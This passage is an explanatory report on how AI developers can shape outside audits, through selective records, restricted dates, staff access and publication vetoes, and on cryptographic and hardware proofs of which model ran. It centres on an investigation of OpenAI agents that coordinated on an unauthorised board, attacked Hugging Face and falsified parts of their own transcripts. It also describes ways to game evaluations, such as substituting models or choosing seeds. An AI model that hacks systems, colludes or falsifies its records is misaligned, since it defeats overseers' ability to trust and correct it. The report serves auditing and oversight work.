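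Each company loaded its own data, and the researchers submitted their code through OpenMined's approval workflow. According to OpenDP, which made the pilot's differential privacy software, LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows, each representing the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. Dailymotion's table linked each video's title and tags to how strongly its algorithm recommended the video. One researcher first produced descriptive statistics for both companies so that the others could build on them.

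The researchers also examined how LinkedIn distributed job postings across industries and compared how evenly the two platforms' algorithms spread attention. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of videos on Dailymotion received 75% of the recommendations, while LinkedIn's algorithm distributed content more evenly.

The companies' choices of data affected what researchers could conclude from these numbers. LinkedIn's table included only top-ranked posts, so a kind of post that the algorithm usually ranked second would hardly appear, even if millions of people saw it. The researchers knew this and could allow for it, as Allen and colleagues had done with the 100-share threshold. They would have found it much harder to allow for an omission that the company hadn't noticed or mentioned.

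The UK government's account lists what the designers thought the data owner and the researcher each needed. Neither list includes evidence that the loaded data was complete or accurate. If Dailymotion had accidentally left out half its users, as Facebook did, the four researchers would have received accurate answers, but only about the other half.

The researchers could have run some checks, such as counting the rows for each day to look for gaps. But the owners set a privacy budget, which limits how much the answers can reveal in total. Each query uses up some of it, so a researcher who used much of her budget to test the data would have less left for her research question. Row counts would also not have revealed an omission that was spread evenly over time.

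According to the UK government's account, this approach "can enable truly independent third party audits at scale". The pilot supports part of that claim. Outsiders got useful answers from LinkedIn and Dailymotion without visiting them, seeing personal records, or going through the long legal reviews that usually delay such work. But they depended on the two companies for the data as much as the election researchers had depended on Meta, and they had fewer chances to talk to the people who had prepared it.

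Another group of experts had anticipated this. The OECD's *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms* (2025) describes their plan to study whether recommendation algorithms draw people towards terrorist content. Twitter informally offered to run the study and suggested using OpenMined's tools. The experts welcomed the tools but replied that auditors would still need some access to the company's systems. They wanted outside researchers to work alongside the engineers to make sure the study took place as designed.

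Platforms delete terrorist content as soon as they identify it, so a study of current posts would find very little. Old logs can show who saw a post before its removal, but only if the company kept the post in the logs. If a remote query found no terrorist content, the researcher couldn't tell from the result whether users had never seen any or the company had deleted the records. A researcher inside the company could ask an engineer, but she would have to think to ask, since the former employees who spoke to Wagner did not expect Meta's researchers to volunteer the answer.

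## How a developer's choice of records, questions and outputs shapes an audit

A developer that decides which records an auditor sees can mislead her even if every record is genuine. Selective exposure means that the host chooses which part of the relevant evidence the auditor sees. A host may do this by accident, as Facebook did when it left out half its American users. It can also choose the questions, the dates, the models she may test, her time on site, the staff she may interview and the findings she may publish. The choice of records is the easiest of these to quantify.

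### What the hidden records could contain

Suppose a developer has 10,000 records of an agent's work and picks 1,000 to show the auditor. The agent did something unsafe in 20 of those 1,000, a rate of 2%, but the auditor wants the rate among all 10,000.

Let s be the share of records the host shows and r the fraction of those that are bad. The records on show contribute sr to the overall rate. The hidden records make up a share 1 − s of the total, so they add nothing if they are all good and 1 − s if they are all bad. The true rate therefore lies in this range:

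sr ≤ true rate ≤ sr + (1 − s)

With s = 0.1 and r = 0.02, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 90.2%. A rate near 90% is hardly plausible, but the auditor can rule it out only by assuming something about how the developer picked the records. The range is always 1 − s wide, so reading the same 1,000 records more carefully doesn't narrow it.

If the auditor instead draws the 1,000 records at random, the developer no longer influences which ones she reads, and her sample differs from the whole only by chance. If 20 are bad, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. If none is bad, she can still put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the true rate p, because the chance of a clean sample, about (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, is below 5% for any higher rate. If the developer picked the records, it would have to show her about 9,890 of the 10,000, with the same 2% bad, to prove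 that the true rate was no higher than 3.1%.

The auditor has to control how the sample is drawn. If 2% of the records are bad and the developer draws 20 random samples of 1,000, the cleanest will typically contain about 12 bad records. The developer could hand over only that sample, report a rate of 1.2%, and say truthfully that it had used a random sample.

### When the list is incomplete

A random sample can represent only the sampling frame, the full list of records from which the auditor draws it. In a hosted audit, the host supplies that list. If the list omits 5% of the agent's tasks, the interval of 1.2% to 3.1% applies only to the other 95%. The missing tasks could be all good or all bad, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 1.2% to 7.9%. Even with a clean sample, the upper limit would be 5.3% rather than 0.3%. Drawing a larger sample from the same list would not reduce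 the uncertainty about the missing tasks.

A developer may not know that its list of test sessions is incomplete. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found three incidents in which its models had hacked into other companies' systems. In September it disclosed a fourth, which had happened in January. According to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, the first review had missed a set of test sessions, which the company identified in August before finding the fourth incident. An outside auditor who relied on the original list could have read all 141,006 sessions without finding that incident.

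Random sampling would have been a poor way to find such incidents anyway. If each of the first three had happened in a single session, a sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 2% chance of including any. To find rare, serious events, an auditor has to search every record, so she depends even more on having a complete list.

### Checking for missing records

The simplest check is to compare the number of records with a count that somebody else made for another purpose. If a developer billed its customers for 10,000 tasks last month and gives the auditor 9,000 records, it has to account for the other 1,000. Matching totals are weaker evidence, because the developer could have padded the list with duplicates or omitted the same tasks from both counts.

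If the software numbers records in sequence as it writes them, a deleted record leaves a gap that shows where it was. Renumbering the records for export removes the gap, and records missing from the end of the list don't leave one. Many systems use random identifiers, which can't reveal missing records this way.

A developer can lock in the contents of its log before anyone knows what auditors will ask, for instance by giving an outside body each day's record count and a cryptographic commitment to the file. Later deletions would then be detectable, but any task the system never recorded would still be missing.

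The auditor can also plant records by submitting, say, 50 tasks through customer accounts that the developer hasn't linked to her, then checking whether they appear in the log. If the log omitted a random 6% of tasks, she would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 50. But if she used only personal accounts, the log could contain all 50 and still omit every task from business customers.

A developer hosting an audit has less control over records that others hold. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. In its own forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An investigator could compare OpenAI's logs with that count. Journalists sometimes find what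 a developer has withheld. CNA reports that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that the company chose not to disclose this until Reuters did. But when an agent misbehaves entirely inside the developer's systems, there may be no outside record.

### The dates and questions OpenAI set

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its San Francisco offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

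OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records came from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the scope as 7 to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's account and the agents' transcripts both support the 13 July date, but checking the 26 June date was outside the investigators' remit.

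These dates were sensible for a study of one attack, but they left out much of the wider incident. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI's report covered this longer period, but the investigators did not see it before publication and were not responsible for confirming its claims.

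METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. METR had proposed questions like the first six in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The seventh question was fair, since the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way, but a "yes" would also shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

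The scope did not allow the investigators to examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's investigation and plans for repair. They could therefore learn a lot about the agents but very little about how OpenAI managed them.

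A developer can steer attention with its questions even when anyone can inspect the model. In 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new vulnerabilities in gpt-oss, whose weights were public. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, praised the invitation but objected that it put little emphasis on familiar harms, such as dangerous relationships between users and chatbots. It was also unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them. A contest for new vulnerabilities could therefore provide little evidence about known ones, even if it attracted excellent work.

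The day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of what a full investigation would need. The table compares that proposal, as The Decoder reported it, with what the investigators received.

| Evidence | METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved | Access to the model behind about 5% of the agents, but not to the one behind the other 95% |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 80 at first, about 1,300 in the end |
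| Staff | Interviews | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Training data | Searches for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| Time | Possibly weeks or months | Six days |

METR had also accepted that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The investigators could not run the main model, which was probably the most serious gap for understanding the agents' motives. They could only read what the model had already done, and could not change its instructions or task to see whether it still attacked. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a reasonable precaution with a dangerous system, but it still limits an investigation.

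### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July for a visit that was supposed to last two days. They began with a partial copy of the message board and about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries from the board. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had assembled the transcripts or what was missing.

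On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but said they were also willing to proceed with what they had if the report clearly described the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because it expected the full request to take substantial extra time. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to ask questions and continue their analysis.

During that visit they learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This is a natural way to find the attackers, but the resulting set could easily overstate how many agents attacked and miss the earlier conversations that led up to the attack.

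They then tested how complete their transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. By the formula given earlier, a type of behaviour that never appeared in their transcripts could have accounted for up to 70% of that activity.

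On the final visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts that it had earlier declined to collect. The set contained 1,196 transcripts, including some that the investigators already had. OpenAI had selected them with a simple text search for the message board's address. Anyone who knows this rule can work out which agents the search would miss, which was much harder to do for the first set.

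When the investigators repeated their test on 100 random messages, they found the exact action that had produced 93, identified the likely agent behind another six, and failed to trace one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, but that the transcripts recorded only a bit over 90% of it because many had small gaps. The sample alone doesn't quite support the first figure, since tracing 99 of 100 messages is consistent with a true share as low as about 94.6%. Even so, the result is a large improvement from 30%.

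The wider data changed the findings. The investigators discovered only on their third visit that agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, and they found clear signs of this in about 7% of the set. Cotra told the New York Times that the team learned of the agents' complex organisation only on its last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back, they would have published a less complete account. They had no right to return, but they could tell readers what was missing, which may have given OpenAI a reason to supply it.

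The test compared two sets of records that OpenAI had supplied. It would not have revealed agents that communicated only through another channel. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same internal system. Wijk and colleagues thought this was consistent with what they had seen, but had not checked it carefully. OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

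### Too much to read in six days

A host can withhold evidence by giving the auditor too little time to read it. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. A million tokens of ordinary English is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people working 14 hours a day for six days could have read about five million tokens, or one or two such transcripts out of 1,300.

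The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI but used the model for free, which would otherwise have cost about $400,000. OpenAI also raised METR's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

OpenAI determined which transcripts the investigators had, and OpenAI's model then determined which passages they were likely to read. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft graph and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. Wijk told the New York Times that the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous". In one case, an agent used stolen credentials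 to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. They saw no specific case of this but were not confident they would have caught one. A model from another company would not have had the same connection to the incident, but using one would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. They also said they could not have studied so much material in the time without AI.

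The AI's analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and even its summaries were too much for the investigators to read. They had the model search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, but for three of these they didn't have time to read and use much of what it found in the full set. More time would have let them check more of the model's work, though it would not have made the model reliable.

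### Who may speak to the auditor

A developer's staff can explain how they assembled a dataset or why a record looks strange. Wijk and colleagues asked to talk to researchers who were working on the incident, spoke to nine of them in some depth, and found many of them forthcoming. They learned from these conversations how OpenAI had selected the first transcripts, which they could not have learned from the transcripts alone.

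Later arrangements gave OpenAI more explicit control. In November 2026 it announced assessments by METR and three other research groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo's assessors can speak to, and Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. The company may want to protect its employees' time and its trade secrets, but these restrictions could also keep an auditor away from the people who know about a problem.

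Suppose 20 engineers work on a system and three of them know about a serious fault. An auditor who picks five at random to meet has about a 60% chance of meeting at least one of the three. If the developer picks the five, it can reduce that chance to zero without asking anyone to lie. If the auditor can see the organisation chart, she can still report which teams she did not meet.

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule protects OpenAI from a careless or mistaken remark. But if an employee reveals a problem that appears in no document, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by declining to attest to them. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits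 its conclusions.

### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The two sides tried to agree on wording wherever something was missing. At the top of the report, the investigators state that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This helps readers, who can't judge the importance of a deleted passage themselves.

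OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, citing its intellectual property. The investigators' private report to the company had contained more than 100. They could paraphrase the others, and they marked where they did. Paraphrasing usually preserved the main point, but they left out at least one passage because they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it. If they had quoted it, readers could have interpreted it themselves.

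Thirty quotations were still more than OpenAI gave the public in its own report. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the two reports, observes that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the model's reasoning word for word. The outside report also had to say where its evidence was weak.

OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR's work depends on good relationships with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They wrote that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and the negotiations over redactions, although they stood by their substantive conclusions. Such concerns can lead an auditor to soften a report's wording even when every fact in it is accurate.

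METR has worked under tighter restrictions. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that non-disclosure agreements covered METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude, leaving it no right to share its findings with outsiders, and that nobody should call that work an audit. By the time METR evaluated GPT-5, it could publish a report after OpenAI had reviewed it. Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions from that report, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none had affected the report's conclusions or tone.

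A developer that can veto publication can shape the public record without editing any review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact METR's review or prevent its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But if ten reviewers examined a company, six favourably and four critically, and the company vetoed three of the critical reviews, the public would see seven honest reviews, six of them favourable.

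In the Anthropic review, the company also chose the evidence, since the reviewers worked solely from its internal risk report. They could find weak arguments and ask for missing explanations, but could not look for facts the report left out. Jurkovic and colleagues called the review "relatively lightweight" and expected different terms in future.

### How outsiders judged the arrangement

The investigators thanked OpenAI's staff for answering questions and collecting data during an unusually busy period, and said the broader datasets had greatly strengthened their report. They called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind. An OpenAI spokesperson also said it set an important precedent, and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

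Others thought the precedent was weak. Buck Shlegeris, who had written about "evidence-laundering" and is chief executive of Redwood, which employs one of the report's authors, told the New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing it. The podcaster Dwarkesh also found the later compromise more concerning. Their criticism is especially strong because it doesn't depend on doubting anything in the report.

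Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected the idea that confidentiality requires such limits. According to The Indian Express, she pointed out that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. This fairly answers the claim that deep access is impossible, but regulators in those industries can often insist on access, whereas METR and Redwood had to negotiate for it.

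Goyal and colleagues describe the project as the only external investigation of the breach, and note that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. That law requires reports only of "critical safety incidents", a narrow category covering death, injury and catastrophic risks that arise outside an evaluation. The newsletter Platformer also noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to publish so much detail. Without the restricted investigation, the public would probably have had only the company's own report.

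In September 2026, Anthropic offered METR broader terms for investigating hacking incidents by Anthropic's own models. METR would see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees would be free to share confidential information with it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and any extension needs Anthropic's consent.

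## Cryptographic and hardware checks on what was run

An investigator with generous access can read every transcript and still not know which weights produced them. The developer's staff can tell her, but they may be mistaken or dishonest. Cryptography and special hardware let the developer prove some facts about a computation to someone who can't watch it and doesn't trust the developer. These facts are narrow, so the value of a proof depends on exactly what the developer has proved.

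### One audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to measure how often a model helps with cyberattacks. Before seeing any of her questions, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The simplest kind is a hash, a short string computed from the whole file of weights. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find another file with the same one. For a large model, the developer would probably use a Merkle tree, which hashes the file in blocks, then hashes those hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. The developer can later show that a particular block belongs to the file by revealing the block and some of the hashes, about 20 for a file of a million blocks.

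The commitment stops the developer from preparing a special model after seeing the test. Without the commitment, the later steps could show only that *some* model gave the answers.

Next, the servers that answer customers prove that they use the committed weights. This stops the developer from submitting one model to the audit and selling another. It is the easiest step to leave out, because the audit works without it.

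The auditor's test then runs against the same commitment. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The developer encrypts its weights, the auditor encrypts her code and questions, and only a protected machine can decrypt them. The machine hashes all three. If the hash of the weights doesn't match the commitment, the developer has loaded the wrong model. The hash of the code would reveal changes to the test that the hash of the weights can't, such as the engineer quietly raising the auditor's threshold in the earlier example.

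The machine signs the result together with the hashes, so nobody can change the score in transit or attach it to a different model. The signed statement should also include a random number that the auditor has just chosen. Otherwise the developer could send her a genuine result from an earlier run. Schnabl and colleagues omit this detail from their description but note that a real system would need it.

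Finally, the auditor verifies the signature, compares the hash of the weights with the published commitment, and compares the other hashes with her own files. To confirm what software the protected machine was running, she also has to rebuild it from source and get the same hash, which Huawei's evaluation centre struggled for years to do. If she skips these comparisons, she may accept a valid signature on a result for the wrong model.

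In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the machine publishes each signed result in a public log. A developer that ran the audit ten times and reported only the best score would leave the other nine results on record. But the design does not cover attacks that only stop the system from working. A developer that hosts the audit controls the power supply and the network, so it could block a result it disliked and blame a fault. The auditor could guard against this by announcing each run before it starts and reporting any that never finishes.

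### Tying the customers' model to the same commitment

As with activations, proofs from the audit don't show which weights customers get unless the deployed system's evidence refers to the same commitment. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, when the developer loads a model to serve customers, a protected machine hashes the weights, compares the hash with the one in the signed audit result, and stops if they differ. If they match, the machine signs a statement with each reply that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. A customer can check this statement to confirm that the audited model wrote her reply.

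The person checking doesn't know what other customers received, since the developer could run a second, unprotected service beside the first. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that looks for prompts resembling known benchmark questions, sends those to the genuine model and sends the rest to a cheaper one. If the provider supplied proofs only on request, it wouldn't need to guess who was checking, because that person would have to ask for one.

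Instead of proving every reply, a developer could let an outsider choose which ones to prove after they have been sent. Each day the developer would publish a commitment to all its replies, and the outsider would then pick some at random. If 1% of the replies were substituted, 300 picks would probably include at least one of them, as in the earlier example, and the developer would be unable to prove it. Customers would have to check that the commitment covered their own replies, or the developer could omit the substituted ones. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) lists this kind of sampling among the uses for a proof system that takes minutes per answer.

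The commitment also has to cover more than the weights. The developer can hash its instructions, filters and settings too, but someone must first decide that the claim should include them.

### Running the computation again

The simplest way to check a computation is to repeat it. A trusted party runs the same prompts on its own copy of the weights and compares the answers. This requires no special hardware or new mathematics, and the party can also read the model's activations or change them to see what happens. But the developer hosted the audit to avoid sharing the weights, so re-execution may suit a government institute with secure facilities better than a private auditor.

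Two machines that correctly run the same model on the same input can also give different answers. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of additions matters. A machine that keeps four digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that the results of ordinary inference change with the low-level software and with how many requests a machine processes together. A tiny difference can change one word of a reply, and every later word depends on that word.

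The checker can avoid that cascade by feeding the recorded reply back into the model and checking each word against the words before it. She still has to tolerate small numerical differences. The system TOPLOC, for example, compares fingerprints of activations and accepts approximate matches. This tolerance lets a dishonest host make changes undetected, as long as they alter the numbers less than switching machines does.

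### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out other software, including the operator's. When it starts, the hardware measures the software by hashing each piece before running it. It combines each new hash with the previous total:

new total = H(old total, hash of the next piece)

H is the hash function, and the final total depends on every piece and their order. The chip signs the total with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract, and this signed statement is the remote attestation. An auditor checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key and compares the total with that of the software she agreed to. A match identifies the software, but she still has to read the code to find out whether it does what she wants.

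OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then named, tried this in a pilot that Beers and Toner describe. Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions. The protected machine produced certificates showing that it had run only code both sides had approved, and the evaluation took less than two hours.

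The model was GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters, and both the model and the questions were already public. The pilot rehearsed a test in which each side would have information to keep secret. Beers and Toner consider the research problems solved but expect the largest models to require significant engineering work. Later tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite suggest that some of that work is now done. However, the pilot let either side veto any computation, and it did not connect the tested model to a deployed one.

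Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of their audit protocol on Amazon's Nitro system. They ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic conversations. The protected machine had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that usually runs large models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on an ordinary GPU.

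They put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference. Their price list suggests this figure is for an unprotected machine without a GPU. The protected runs cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from the lack of a GPU, and they expect an overhead of perhaps five times on GPUs with built-in protection.

The compressed model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, while the GPU copy, which also ran with a different context size, scored 58.9%. This difference matters because the protocol lets a developer have a protected machine compress a model and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. The developer can then audit the small version and deploy the large one. The signature proves where the small model came from, but not that the two behave alike.

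### When the suspect owns the machine

Protected hardware appeals to people who rent computers from a cloud company and don't want its staff to see their data. The company has the machines in its building but usually has little to gain from attacking one customer's work. In a hosted audit, the developer may have the machine, skilled engineers, plenty of time and a strong interest in the result.

According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the declared threat model for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Researchers have published physical attacks that defeat some kinds of protected hardware. A developer that extracted a chip's signing key could sign a statement that any software had produced any result, and the auditor's checks would all succeed.

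Schnabl and colleagues include physical attackers in their threat model and rely on encrypted memory to stop them. They acknowledge that everyone must trust the hardware vendor, which in their prototype is Amazon. The prototype ran in Amazon's cloud, so a developer using it would not have had the machine in its own building. For a hosted audit, moving the protected machine to a data centre that neither the developer nor the auditor controls might improve security more than a better chip would.

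Another option is to repeat the audit on hardware from several makers, so that a developer would have to compromise every kind to fake a consistent result. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that each extra machine also holds the secret weights and questions, and a single compromised one could leak them.

Even hardware that a determined developer could break would stop most accidental substitutions, because an employee who loads the wrong file will get the wrong hash. A deliberate attack on a chip requires equipment and planning, so the people involved could not plausibly call it an oversight.

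### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the auditor to trust a chip maker. For a language model, Solberg writes the claim to be proved as

y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, W is the set of weights fixed by the published commitment, r is a random seed that the server did not choose, and F is the exact procedure that computes y from x, W and r.

The developer, as the prover, writes the computation as a huge set of equations and commits to every number in them, including the activations. The verifier then tests the equations at random points. This works because two different straight lines cross at most once. If someone falsely claims that two lines are the same, a verifier who compares them at one of a billion points, chosen at random, has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of picking the point where they meet and missing the difference. Proof systems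 use more complicated curves and far more points. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain how a method named sumcheck uses such tests to verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds.

Wang's system produces a separate proof for each layer of a model. Each proof includes fingerprints of the numbers that entered and left the layer. The auditor checks that each layer's output matches the next layer's input, and checks every layer against the commitment to the weights. The developer therefore can't replace a layer with one that needs less computation. Wang projects that GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes if the layers run one after another.

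Proofs for larger models used to be impractical. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply with zkLLM, a system from 2024, would take about 18 days, because each new token would need its own proof. More recent systems can prove a whole sequence at once, and some are much faster.

| System | Model | Reported speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU |
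| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second, up to 1,024 at a time | One H100 GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |

These figures are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things at different levels of security. The last figure is a start-up's own claim, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the company has not published its code.

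Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

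The mathematics protects whoever checks the proof, even from a dishonest prover, so it is less worrying that a developer wrote the software. But that person does need a correct verifier program. Anthropic published two, one of them written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so somebody outside the company would have to check.

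The cost is manageable for an audit but not for a whole service. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proving 10,000 requests for an audit would cost $640. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day with a model of that size would pay about $16 million a day to prove them all, which is another reason to prove only a random sample.

However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 would reveal the weights. Two audits of 10,000 requests each could therefore reveal the weights. Solberg recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Infobae reports that the time a proof takes might leak something about the weights.

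### Gaps in what the proofs cover

The procedure F is usually the whole-number version of the model mentioned earlier. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the ordinary model on the most likely token at only 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. If a developer proved its answers in the audit with this version but served customers the ordinary one, the audit would have tested a different configuration from the one it served. The developer could avoid this by serving everyone the whole-number version. Solberg's software ran that version as fast as a common 8-bit format for one request at a time, but at 79% of that format's speed for 32 at once.

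*FlashProve-Next* proposes a way to prove the ordinary computation without changing how the developer serves the model or revealing any hidden prompt or reasoning. This would remove much of the problem, but the main test so far took 450 seconds on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the work comes from a single independent researcher.

A dishonest host can also exploit the random seed. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request 10% of the time. If the host can draw up to three answers and return the first harmless one, the auditor will see harm in only 0.1% of her tests, even though every answer came from the committed weights. Sable prevents this by fixing the seed in the statement it proves. FlashProve does not check sampling. By default it checks only the most likely next token, and it accepts a truncated reply as valid, so a host could cut off a harmful ending.

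The length of agent transcripts is a problem for auditors who rely on proofs. Sable has produced proofs for sequences of up to 16,384 tokens and FlashProve handles 1,024, while many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to several million. An auditor could ask for proofs of short excerpts, but she would have to choose them well.

Proofs can also cover an audit's result. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove that a committed model reaches a stated score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The auditor could verify the score without seeing each answer, although she would lose the chance to notice something odd in them. Xia and colleagues report a time of 131 seconds for the operations the method covers in one 512-token test of a 13-billion-parameter model.

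Most of these systems hide activations, which is a drawback for white-box audits. Since the developer has already committed to the activations, it could in principle reveal a few and prove they are genuine. To let an auditor change activations, the developer would have to write and prove a different computation.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that requires less computation than zkLLM but reveals some activations. The customer inspects a randomly chosen path through the computation. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The guarantee is weaker because the customer checks only part of the computation, and each check reveals some of the model's weights to her.

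### Logs that show tampering

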